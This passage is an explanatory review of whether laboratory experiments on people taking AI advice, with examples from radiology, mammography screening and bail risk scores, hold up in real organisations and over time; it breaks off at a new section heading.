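# Whether laboratory findings on human decisions with AI advice hold in organisations and over time

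## What the experiments measure and what it means for a finding to transfer

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine offers a recommendation and a person makes the decision. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram before a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A judge setting bail sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. The outcome depends on how good the machine is and on what the person does with its advice. A large body of research now examines how people respond to such advice.

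Most of this research consists of laboratory experiments, which are controlled studies, in person or online, where the researcher sets the cases, the advice and the rewards. A field study examines decisions people make in their actual work, whether or not the researcher randomises who receives advice. Laboratory participants typically judge a few dozen cases in one sitting and never see the system again, unlike a radiologist who uses the same software every morning for years and whose decisions affect patients. Findings about the participants may not hold for the radiologist, and it is hard to judge whether they do without knowing what the experiments measure.

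### An advice experiment, trial by trial

Suppose the task is to estimate house prices. A participant reads a short description of a house (floor area, age, neighbourhood) and enters a first estimate of $300,000. The screen then shows an AI system's estimate of $360,000. The participant can revise the first estimate, and changes it to $320,000. The same steps are repeated for other houses. At the end, the researcher pays the participant a fixed fee and, in some experiments, a bonus that is larger the closer the final estimates are to the true sale prices.

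From these three numbers the researcher can compute the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the example this gives (320,000 − 300,000) / (360,000 − 300,000) = 20,000 / 60,000, or about 0.33. The weight is 0 if the participant ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it outright. It is above 1 if they overshot the advice and below 0 if they moved away from it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. This is a gap in the measure, since advice that matches a person's own estimate may well change their confidence.

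The weight of advice measures how far a participant's estimate moves towards the advice, not whether it becomes more accurate. If the house sold for $350,000, the participant's error fell from $50,000 to $30,000. If it sold for $305,000, the same shift increased the error from $5,000 to $15,000.

Many tasks have categorical answers, such as tumour or no tumour, so researchers cannot measure how far a participant moves towards the machine's answer. Instead, they count how often a participant who initially disagreed with the machine switches to its answer. Reliance is the broader term for how often, and on which cases, a person follows the machine's recommendation. The choice of cases can matter more than the frequency. Two people may each follow the machine on 85 cases out of 100, but one may reject mostly its mistakes and the other mostly its correct answers.

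### Augmentation and synergy

Performance measures compare the scores of people with AI advice to those of people alone and the AI alone. If, on 100 yes-or-no cases, people alone get 70 right, the AI alone gets 85 right, and people who see the AI's advice get 80 right, the advice has improved people's score by 10 points. Researchers call this improvement augmentation. Synergy means that people with AI advice do better than whichever is better alone, the people or the AI. In this example synergy is minus 5 points.

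A person who accepted every recommendation would score 85. One who scored 80 might have overridden the machine on 15 cases, correcting 5 of its errors and replacing 10 of its right answers with wrong ones. Synergy requires more corrections than new errors, so the person needs some way of telling when the machine is wrong. Augmentation requires much less, because when the machine is more accurate than the person, following it even part of the time will usually raise the person's score above what they would get alone.

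The relevant comparison depends on the decision an organisation faces. A hospital that will keep a radiologist in charge regardless of the results needs the figure for augmentation. An organisation that could let the machine decide alone also needs the figure for synergy, because a negative value means that human involvement makes the measured outcome worse.

To pool results from tasks scored in percentages, dollars or minutes, meta-analysts convert each comparison into a standardised difference. One such measure, Hedges' g, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ten-point gain is a g of about 0.5 and the five-point shortfall about −0.25.

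*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 such effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers reporting experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, so the estimate can be updated automatically as new papers appear. The pooled effect for augmentation was g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal curve, the average assisted person outscores about 70 per cent of unaided people. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI working alone. For these, the pooled synergy was g = −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), meaning that people working with the AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

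The same team had already reported this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which synthesised 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with older systems that classify or predict. It found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. The two collections share almost no studies, so their agreement in direction is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to one generation of technology. The differences in effect size deserve less attention, because the tasks and systems also differ and the two confidence intervals for augmentation overlap.

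Both averages combine widely varying results. In the 2026 data, more than 90 per cent of the variation among effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the pooled figure poorly predicts the effect in any particular application. The best predictor of augmentation was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because features of people, tasks and systems overlap across studies.

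Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, a pattern that can arise when weak results from small studies go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies added none. The 0.53 figure combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, on tasks that include producing content as well as judging cases, so it is not strictly a measure of the effect of advice. The synergy estimate is based on 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues remove outliers, but stays clearly below zero. They also state that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance.

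### The typical study

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, coded what participants experienced in all 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis's averages. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice trials and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned the correct answer after a case.

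The counts behind this profile, across the 370 effect sizes, are as follows.

| Feature of the experiment | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|
| Laboratory or online setting | 370 |
| Field setting | 0 |
| One session only | 332 |
| Practice trials available | 155 |
| Outcome feedback during the main task | 98 |
| Pay tied to performance | 141 |
| No performance incentive | 88 |
| Incentives not reported | 141 |
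| Advice visible while the person decides | 236 |
| First estimate, then advice, then revision | 114 |

The zero in the field row matters most for the question of transfer. An analysis can show whether a result varies with some feature only if that feature varies in the data, and the setting does not vary here. The 2024 average, however precise, therefore cannot show whether the same people would have behaved differently at work. None of the participants had a second task competing for their attention, whereas most people at work do.

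The last two rows concern the procedure. Fewer than a third of the effect sizes come from trials like the house-price example above, where people give a first estimate before they see the advice. In most of the others, the advice is on the screen from the start, so researchers don't know what the person would have answered on that case without it. They therefore can't compute a weight of advice and have to infer the machine's influence by comparing groups.

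Few studies gave participants feedback, which limits what the literature can show about change over time. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback, and synergy tended to be higher in those conditions, though this finding is tentative. Only three of the ten looked at how the use of AI changed across trials; the rest reported one average for the whole session. Berger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, only 6 of which gave outcome feedback. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy weeks later whether the software was right, but the typical participant leaves after thirty cases without finding out.

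This profile describes the studies in the 2024 collection. Experiments with chatbots and coding assistants, which make up most of the newer collection, may differ in several respects.

### What has to hold for a finding to transfer

External validity is the degree to which a causal finding holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. These four categories follow *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), which applies external validity both to variation within an experiment and to cases the experiment did not include. If an experiment recruits students and nurses, researchers can check directly whether advice helps both groups. Whether advice would help surgeons is also a question of external validity, but answering it requires a further argument or a new study.

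In studies of AI advice, all four parts can differ between the experiment and the workplace. The people in the experiment may be crowdworkers, while the people of interest are radiologists. The setting may be a browser window instead of a ward at the end of a night shift. The treatment is the advice, and simulated recommendations with an error rate fixed in advance are a different treatment from a commercial product that its maker updates twice a year. The outcome may be the share of thirty cases answered correctly, while a hospital needs to know about missed cancers and time per patient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for trials of AI use, adopts the same definition and names convenience samples, short artificial tasks and rapidly changing systems among the main threats to transfer. It recommends treating a single study as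 evidence about one specific configuration.

Accuracy also doesn't measure cognitive coherence, which is how well a person's judgements fit with one another and how well their decision fits their own reading of the case. A radiologist who accepts the AI's advice while still reading the image the opposite way may be right more often but less coherent.

A causal effect can depend on its surroundings. Shadish and colleagues compare causes to a lighted match, which starts a forest fire only where there is oxygen and dry fuel. They give the example of Endostatin, a drug that a team in Boston reported to shrink tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Boston, until their scientists travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject it. The original finding was sound, but it depended on conditions that nobody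 had fully written down. The effect of advice from a machine may also depend on conditions that an experiment can supply without anyone noticing, such as time to look again at a disputed case or some knowledge of where the machine tends to fail.

A laboratory finding transfers if it holds in a field setting, either in direction only or in size as well. If advice raises accuracy by 10 points in an experiment and by 2 points in a clinic, the direction has transferred but the size has not. The direction may be enough for a theory of how people use advice. But a hospital weighing the gain against the price of the software and the minutes it adds to each reading needs to know the size, and could well decide differently at 2 points than at 10. A finding can also fail to transfer in direction, when something that helps in the laboratory does harm at work.

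Whether a finding transfers also depends on the comparison it uses. Suppose the machine still scores 85, but the professionals score 88 on their own, where the laboratory participants scored 70. If the professionals used the advice exactly as the participants did, the finding about reliance would transfer, but there would be no reason to expect the same ten-point gain in performance, and synergy would now require a score above 88.

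### The dispute over laboratory evidence

The debate over whether laboratory findings transfer is much older than AI advice. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often expect the wrong thing of experiments, many of which are not meant to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. They test a theory's predictions under artificial conditions, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. One example is automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation when other available information shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An experiment in which people follow a plainly wrong recommendation on a screen shows that this bias is possible, but does not measure how common it is among air traffic controllers.

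The defence has a limit. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, says that experiments that test theories need not be externally valid, but those that document phenomena or advise policymakers must be. Much of the work on AI advice falls into the second group, at least once somebody cites it in a procurement decision or a regulation.

The best-known argument against generalising too easily from the laboratory comes from economics. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) lists five influences on behaviour, besides money, that can differ between the laboratory and the field: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, the self-selection of participants, and the stakes. In the paper's model, a person's utility is the sum of a moral payoff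 and a wealth payoff. Scrutiny affects the moral payoff, so people in the model behave more generously when they know an experimenter is watching.

That mechanism applies only partly to AI advice. Levitt and List aimed their argument mainly at games about fairness and trust, and say that where a choice has no moral component their model reduces to ordinary wealth maximisation. Estimating a house price is close to that case, unlike deciding whether to detain a defendant. Context, self-selection and stakes remain relevant to both. They also remark in passing that laboratory participants have little experience with the task and cannot consult friends or experts, which may matter even more for AI advice. In an advice experiment the machine is often the only adviser available, whereas at work people can also ask a colleague.

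Colin Camerer, another economist, replied to them in 2011, defending the laboratory's record. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, still call the issue largely unresolved and attribute this partly to vagueness about which settings the games are meant to represent. If behaviour in a game doesn't match behaviour in some field setting, defenders can reply that the game was never about that setting. If it does match, they can easily construct an analogy afterwards. Such vagueness is harder to justify in research on AI advice. An experiment with chest X-rays has an obvious counterpart in a radiology department, although one in which crowdworkers price houses corresponds less clearly to any profession.

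A more productive approach has been to compare laboratory and field estimates of the same effect. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, assembled 217 such comparisons from 82 meta-analyses in psychology. Laboratory results from industrial and organisational psychology, which studies behaviour at work, predicted field results most reliably. Those from social psychology changed sign most often. Large effects held up better than medium and small ones, which a digest by the British Psychological Society explains by noting that a small disturbance is enough to reverse a small effect. Mitchell concluded, in a release from the Association for Psychological Science, that one has to assess external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

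This record is only moderately reassuring for AI advice. The subject is close to the psychology of work, where findings transferred best. But Mitchell suggests that they transferred well because researchers tried to recreate features of the workplace in the laboratory, and an experiment with thirty unpaid or lightly paid judgements in a browser recreates few of them. The pooled augmentation effect of 0.53 is also medium by the usual convention, so it is not among the effects that transferred most reliably.

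The size of an effect can still transfer from the laboratory to the field. The economists Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas compared 11 experiments with 23 field studies of how one worker's productivity affects that of co-workers. According to Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?*, a 1 per cent rise in co-workers' productivity went with an average rise in a worker's own of 0.15 per cent in the experiments and 0.11 per cent in the field studies. Herbst and Mas called the match surprising, because even defenders of the laboratory had argued that its findings might generalise only qualitatively. The result rules out the view that laboratory magnitudes are always meaningless, but it concerns one well-studied effect, and close averages do not guarantee that any given experiment matches any given workplace.

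List, who co-wrote the 2007 critique, defends laboratory experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026). He notes that the share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, and argues that four designs complement one another. The designs differ in who takes part, how artificial the environment is, and whether people know they are being studied. In radiology, a laboratory experiment might show scans to students. An artefactual field experiment would give the researcher's task to practising radiologists. In a framed field experiment, radiologists would work on their normal kind of case, knowing they were being studied. In a natural field experiment, they would do their ordinary work without knowing about the study.

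List argues that these designs estimate different quantities, and that economists too often report the results as competing measurements of the same quantity. On this view, a 10-point gain among students and a 2-point gain among working radiologists can both be correct. The results would conflict only if they came from the same kind of people doing the same task. Otherwise, the difference shows that the effect changes with the conditions, and the useful next step is to find out which condition is responsible.

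List also reports an analysis of 86 meta-scientific studies in which differences in design and analysis accounted for more of the variation in experimental effects than differences in population did. If that holds for AI advice, replacing crowdworkers with doctors while keeping the thirty cases on a screen may do less than expected to close the gap between laboratory and workplace results.

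## Differences in participants, cases and stakes

The simplest way to bring an advice experiment closer to the workplace is to recruit people who do the work. Researchers can also give them a realistic selection of cases and attach consequences to their answers. Because researchers control all three, they can measure how much each one changes the results and sometimes correct for it.

### Lay people and professionals

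Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gain less from AI than other participants, but a hospital cannot tell from this result whether to revise a laboratory estimate up or down. Online experiments could understate the benefit at work, but the other participants included students as well as professionals, and the team compared many such groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. Online experiments could also overstate the benefit, because professionals are usually better than lay people at their own task, and AI adds little when the person is already better than the AI.

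Professional training does not remove automation bias. Simulator experiments in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found it in experienced airline pilots as well as in students. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms wrongly followed the AI in 20 to 45 per cent of cases. Less experienced readers were more susceptible.

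*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Every participant saw chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers independently varied whether the screen also showed the AI's predicted probability for each condition and whether it showed the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four versions of the task.

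For each patient, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that a condition was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Most radiologists read each patient once, but 68 read the same patients both with and without the AI. Comparing their two readings shows how the advice changed one person's judgement of one case, which cannot be learned from an experiment that only compares groups.

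The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18 per cent, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, augmentation was large when the AI outperformed the humans.

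The flat average hides effects that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. They also gained when they had been unsure themselves, and lost when they had already been confident that the patient did not have the condition. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update a belief:

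log(odds after advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's prediction if the condition is present divided by the probability of that prediction if the condition is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and uses the likelihood ratio that applies given what they have already seen in the image. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

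Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The AI also predicts disease, and its prediction taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. But the prediction is based largely on the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen it the ratio is only 1.25. The correct odds are 4 × 1.25 = 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent and gives the AI full weight arrives at 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the weight b is one half, the radiologist multiplies by the square root of 4 instead, arrives at 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, and is still overconfident despite underweighting the AI.

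Agarwal and colleagues show that counting the same evidence twice can make advice harmful, whereas underweighting alone cannot, because a person who moves too little in the right direction never ends up worse off. They estimate that, unless training can correct the errors, the best policy is to send most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

Evidence conflicts on whether experience predicts who benefits from AI advice. If it did, a hospital could adjust a laboratory result for the seniority of its staff. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, tested a system for diagnosing mouth lesions on ten dental specialists and observed that the less experienced gained more. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a secondary analysis of data from the chest X-ray experiment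 that found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted the effect of AI. The second result deserves far more weight because the dental study had only three or four people at each level of experience.

### The same readers in the clinic and the laboratory

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally read the same scans at Stanford University Hospital, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. This is reassuring, but because the two groups were different people, a cleaner test is to have the same people read the same images in both the experiment and the hospital.

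Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, each radiologist reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. This matters for research on AI advice, which the study did not test, because augmentation is a gain over people's unaided score. If the laboratory lowers that score, AI has more room to help there than in the clinic.

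A later comparison suggested the opposite. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) gave ten expert readers in New South Wales 200 examinations each from their own past work. Some reread them at their usual clinical workstation and again in a laboratory built to resemble it. Others read in the laboratory without the patient's earlier mammograms, which they would normally have had. Agreement with the original reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory, and 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier images. When another five experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement with themselves was 0.77, which is about the most one could expect. The laboratory setting therefore made almost no difference to agreement, though the lack of earlier images may have reduced it.

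The readers in this study did, if anything, slightly better in the test than in their original reports. Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of cases. For each reader, the researchers aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed. This selection kept clinical sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader catches, to not much more than half, so readers would tend to do better on a second look. In two earlier studies, sensitivity was higher in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest this was because readers there had computer-aided detection or additional images that the laboratory version lacked.

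The comparisons suggest that the information people have about a case matters more than where they take part. Many advice experiments show participants only the information the AI can process. One senior clinician told Turchi and colleagues, "We don't actually work this way," and explained that a diagnosis also depends on whether the patient smokes, wears braces or is old. The participants also said they would consult the AI mainly on difficult cases, not on every image in rapid succession. An experiment that leaves out the patient's history puts the clinician at a disadvantage but doesn't affect an AI that uses only images, so it may overstate how much professionals need the AI.

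### How common the condition is

Experiments usually contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary work does. Soh and colleagues put the incidence of breast cancer at about seven per 1,000 women, so a radiologist given 200 ordinary mammograms would see one or two cancers, too few to measure how well they detect it. Researchers therefore raise the share of positive cases, sometimes to half.

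This changes what the system's advice means. The table shows how a system with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would classify 10,000 women at two levels of prevalence, the share who have cancer. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the system leaves unflagged.

| | Prevalence 50 per cent | Prevalence 0.6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Women without cancer | 5,000 | 9,940 |
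| Correct flags | 4,500 | 54 |
| False flags | 500 | 994 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 5% |

In general,

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The software is identical in both columns. A participant in the enriched experiment would usually be right to trust a flag, but a radiologist in screening who trusted every flag would recall about eighteen healthy women for each one with cancer. A flag that is right 5 per cent of the time may still justify a second look, because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Even so, the level of reliance that works in the experiment is wrong for screening. The percentage of correct decisions, the usual score, also becomes misleading. Someone who judged every case healthy would be right 50 per cent of the time in the experiment and 99.4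 per cent of the time in screening, without finding any cancers.

People also change how they read images when positive cases are common. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues assembled the mammograms of 758 women screened in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read them without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, discussing any case that either reader had flagged. The original screening decisions on the same images provide a third set of results.

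| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study readers caught many more of the cancers than the original readers and wrongly recalled about a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers the list contained and, without quite realising it, lowered their threshold for calling a case suspicious. The study can't prove this, because the original readers were different people and had access to patients' biopsy history and reported symptoms. But differences in skill alone can't easily explain such large increases in both cancers caught and healthy women recalled.

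The effect of the AI then depends on the readers' existing threshold for recalling women. The manufacturer's software was set to match the specificity of ordinary screening, and the study readers moved towards that specificity. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, but they wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Readers in ordinary screening are already much more cautious about recalling anyone than the study readers were, so the same software may well change their decisions in the opposite direction.

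### Breast screening from test sets to a randomised trial

Mammography is one of the few fields in which machine advice has gone from enriched test sets into routine use and then, in a newer form, into a large randomised trial. The first version was computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. American regulators approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets.

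Records from 43 mammography facilities in three American states cover 429,345 mammograms between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The facilities chose whether to adopt the software, so the change in performance may have other explanations. However, it persisted after adjustment for patient, radiologist and facility characteristics, and it did not diminish over the months of use.

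The rarity of cancer in screening explains much of the software's disappointing performance. The software placed up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists in screening saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. In a test set with many cancers, there are far fewer false marks for each true one, and an unnecessary recall harms no one.

The record of the older software isn't uniformly poor. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. An organisation short of radiologists may care more about whether the software can replace a second reader than about whether it improves the work of a reader who would have worked alone anyway.

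Modern AI is better at the task, but its results also depend on the type of study. According to *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one current system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83 to 86 per cent and specificity from 77 to 79 per cent in a reader study. It also cites a review in which AI alone outperformed human readers in such studies but did about as well as humans when compared with past decisions from ordinary screening. A laboratory effect like the one Gur and colleagues measured would produce this pattern, because it lowers human readers' scores without affecting the AI's.

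The strongest evidence from practice is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was enough to establish that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

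The benefit that reader studies suggested did appear in practice in this trial, without the rise in false alarms that came with the older software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists. The size of the benefit is harder to compare with the reader studies, because the trial tested more than advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions on individual images. The 6.7-point gain is the combined effect of both uses.

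Sorting examinations by risk also changes the mix of cases each reader sees. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to lower their threshold on a high-risk list and raise it on a low-risk one. Readers in their own study seem to have lowered theirs when many of the cases were cancers. They suggest that a screening programme could use this shift deliberately, since extra suspicion is more useful where cancer is more likely. If this happened in Sweden, some of the gain came from the same shift that makes results from enriched experiments hard to generalise.

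### What a wrong answer costs

Participants in most advice experiments lose little by being wrong. They may therefore follow a machine's advice because checking it isn't worth the effort, and may be more careful when an error matters.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so relying on it was a mistake rather than sensible delegation.

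In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions in the first and 44 per cent in the second, compared with 6 and 3 per cent for people who could consult the AI. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

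| Experiment and outcome | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Third: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Fourth: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Fifth: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

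Stakes made people more careful with the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants with stakes asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes, and got more answers right. But even with money at risk, people with the AI declined to answer far less often than people without it, and were correct far less often. In the fourth experiment, participants with stakes and AI were right on 16 per cent of questions, declined 8 per cent and were wrong on 76 per cent, which over six questions comes to a loss of about 36 cents. Those with stakes but no AI lost about 3 cents. The loss with AI was large relative to the basic payment of £0.30.

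Stakes raised people's willingness to say "I don't know" by roughly similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase with AI. AI therefore discouraged people from saying "I don't know" when stakes were small as well as when there were none. It is unknown whether this would hold with advice that is usually right, because the system in these experiments was almost never right.

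Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that became more likely the more accurate their probabilities were, and found no significant change in the effects of AI or clinical history. One plausible reason is that the radiologists were already working about as carefully as they do for real patients, which would fit the finding that they were about as accurate as the original Stanford readers. A person answering film trivia for thirty pence has more room to increase their effort. The bonus also depended partly on a random draw, which may have weakened the incentive.

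Neither experiment had stakes close to those of a missed cancer. Other kinds of consequ­ence may also affect people differently from money. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were held accountable for their accuracy relied less on faulty automation. At work, people may have to justify a decision to a patient or a superior, and may face legal or political liability that a bonus cannot reproduce.

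### Reweighting a result for different cases

When an experiment reports its effect separately for each type of case, anyone who knows the case mix of a workplace can recalculate the average for that workplace:

effect in the target setting = Σ (effect in each case type × share of that type in the target setting)

Σ means adding up the products over all case types. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 2 points on easy cases and by 12 points on hard ones. In an experiment where half the cases are hard, the average gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 points. In a clinic where one case in ten is hard, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the laboratory result had failed to transfer, even though the effect on each type of case was the same in both settings.

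The chest X-ray experiment shows where this would be useful. Its average effect of roughly zero combines a gain where the AI was confident that a condition was absent with a loss where it was unsure. A department whose patients are mostly healthy, so that the AI is usually confident, could expect a better result than this average, while one that receives mainly ambiguous referrals could expect a worse one. The calculation needs only the experiment's effect at each level of AI confidence and how often each level occurs in the department.

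Reweighting also assumes that the effect within each type is the same in both settings, and that assumption can fail badly. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI reduced wrongful recalls among healthy women from 33 to 14 per 100, a fall of 19. In real screening nearly everyone is healthy, so reweighting would predict a fall of almost 19 per 100 women screened. But the original screening readers had wrongly recalled fewer than 2 in 100 of these healthy women, so a fall that large is impossible. The high share of cancers in the study had changed how the readers treated healthy cases, so adjusting the shares cannot recover the effect of AI on healthy women in ordinary screening.

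A second difficulty is that the workplace may have cases that the experiment left out. Suppose 60 per cent of a clinic's cases are easy adult cases, 10 per cent are hard adult cases and 30 per cent are children, but the experiment included only adults. With gains of 2 points on easy cases and 12 on hard ones, the adults contribute 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 points to the clinic's average. If the effect on children could lie anywhere between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 10, that average lies between −0.6 and 5.4, so the experiment can't establish whether the advice helps overall. A larger sample of adults would make the 2.4 more precise but leave the range almost as wide.

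If an experiment held a condition constant for every participant, it has no estimates for any case under a different condition. Suppose every participant was rested and had nothing else to do, but a hospital wants to know what the advice will do on a night shift with the telephone ringing. The hospital needs estimates for easy and hard cases read by a tired, interrupted radiologist. The experiment provides neither, so the hospital has nothing to multiply by the shares of easy and hard cases, even if it knows those shares exactly. It could reuse the figures of 2 and 12 by assuming that fatigue and interruptions make no difference, but the answer would then depend on that assumption. The same problem arises for a radiologist in the third year of working with the software, because a single-session experiment includes no cases read after such long use.

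## Incentives and competing aims, shown in the courts

Money is the easiest stake for a researcher to add to an experiment, but judges setting bail have other concerns. A judge may lose the next election if a released defendant commits a serious crime, and may also have aims that a bonus for accuracy does not reward, such as keeping a teenager out of jail. American courts have given judges algorithmic risk scores for more than twenty years. Researchers have studied the effects using written cases, natural experiments (where a policy change or a cutoff substitutes for random assignment) and randomised trials.

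A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes almost all the tools in use as weighted checklists, which add up points for age, earlier convictions and similar facts. Courts usually attach a recommended action to each range of scores and leave the decision to the judge. The tools are much simpler than the AI in recent experiments, and only moderately accurate. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

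### Written cases

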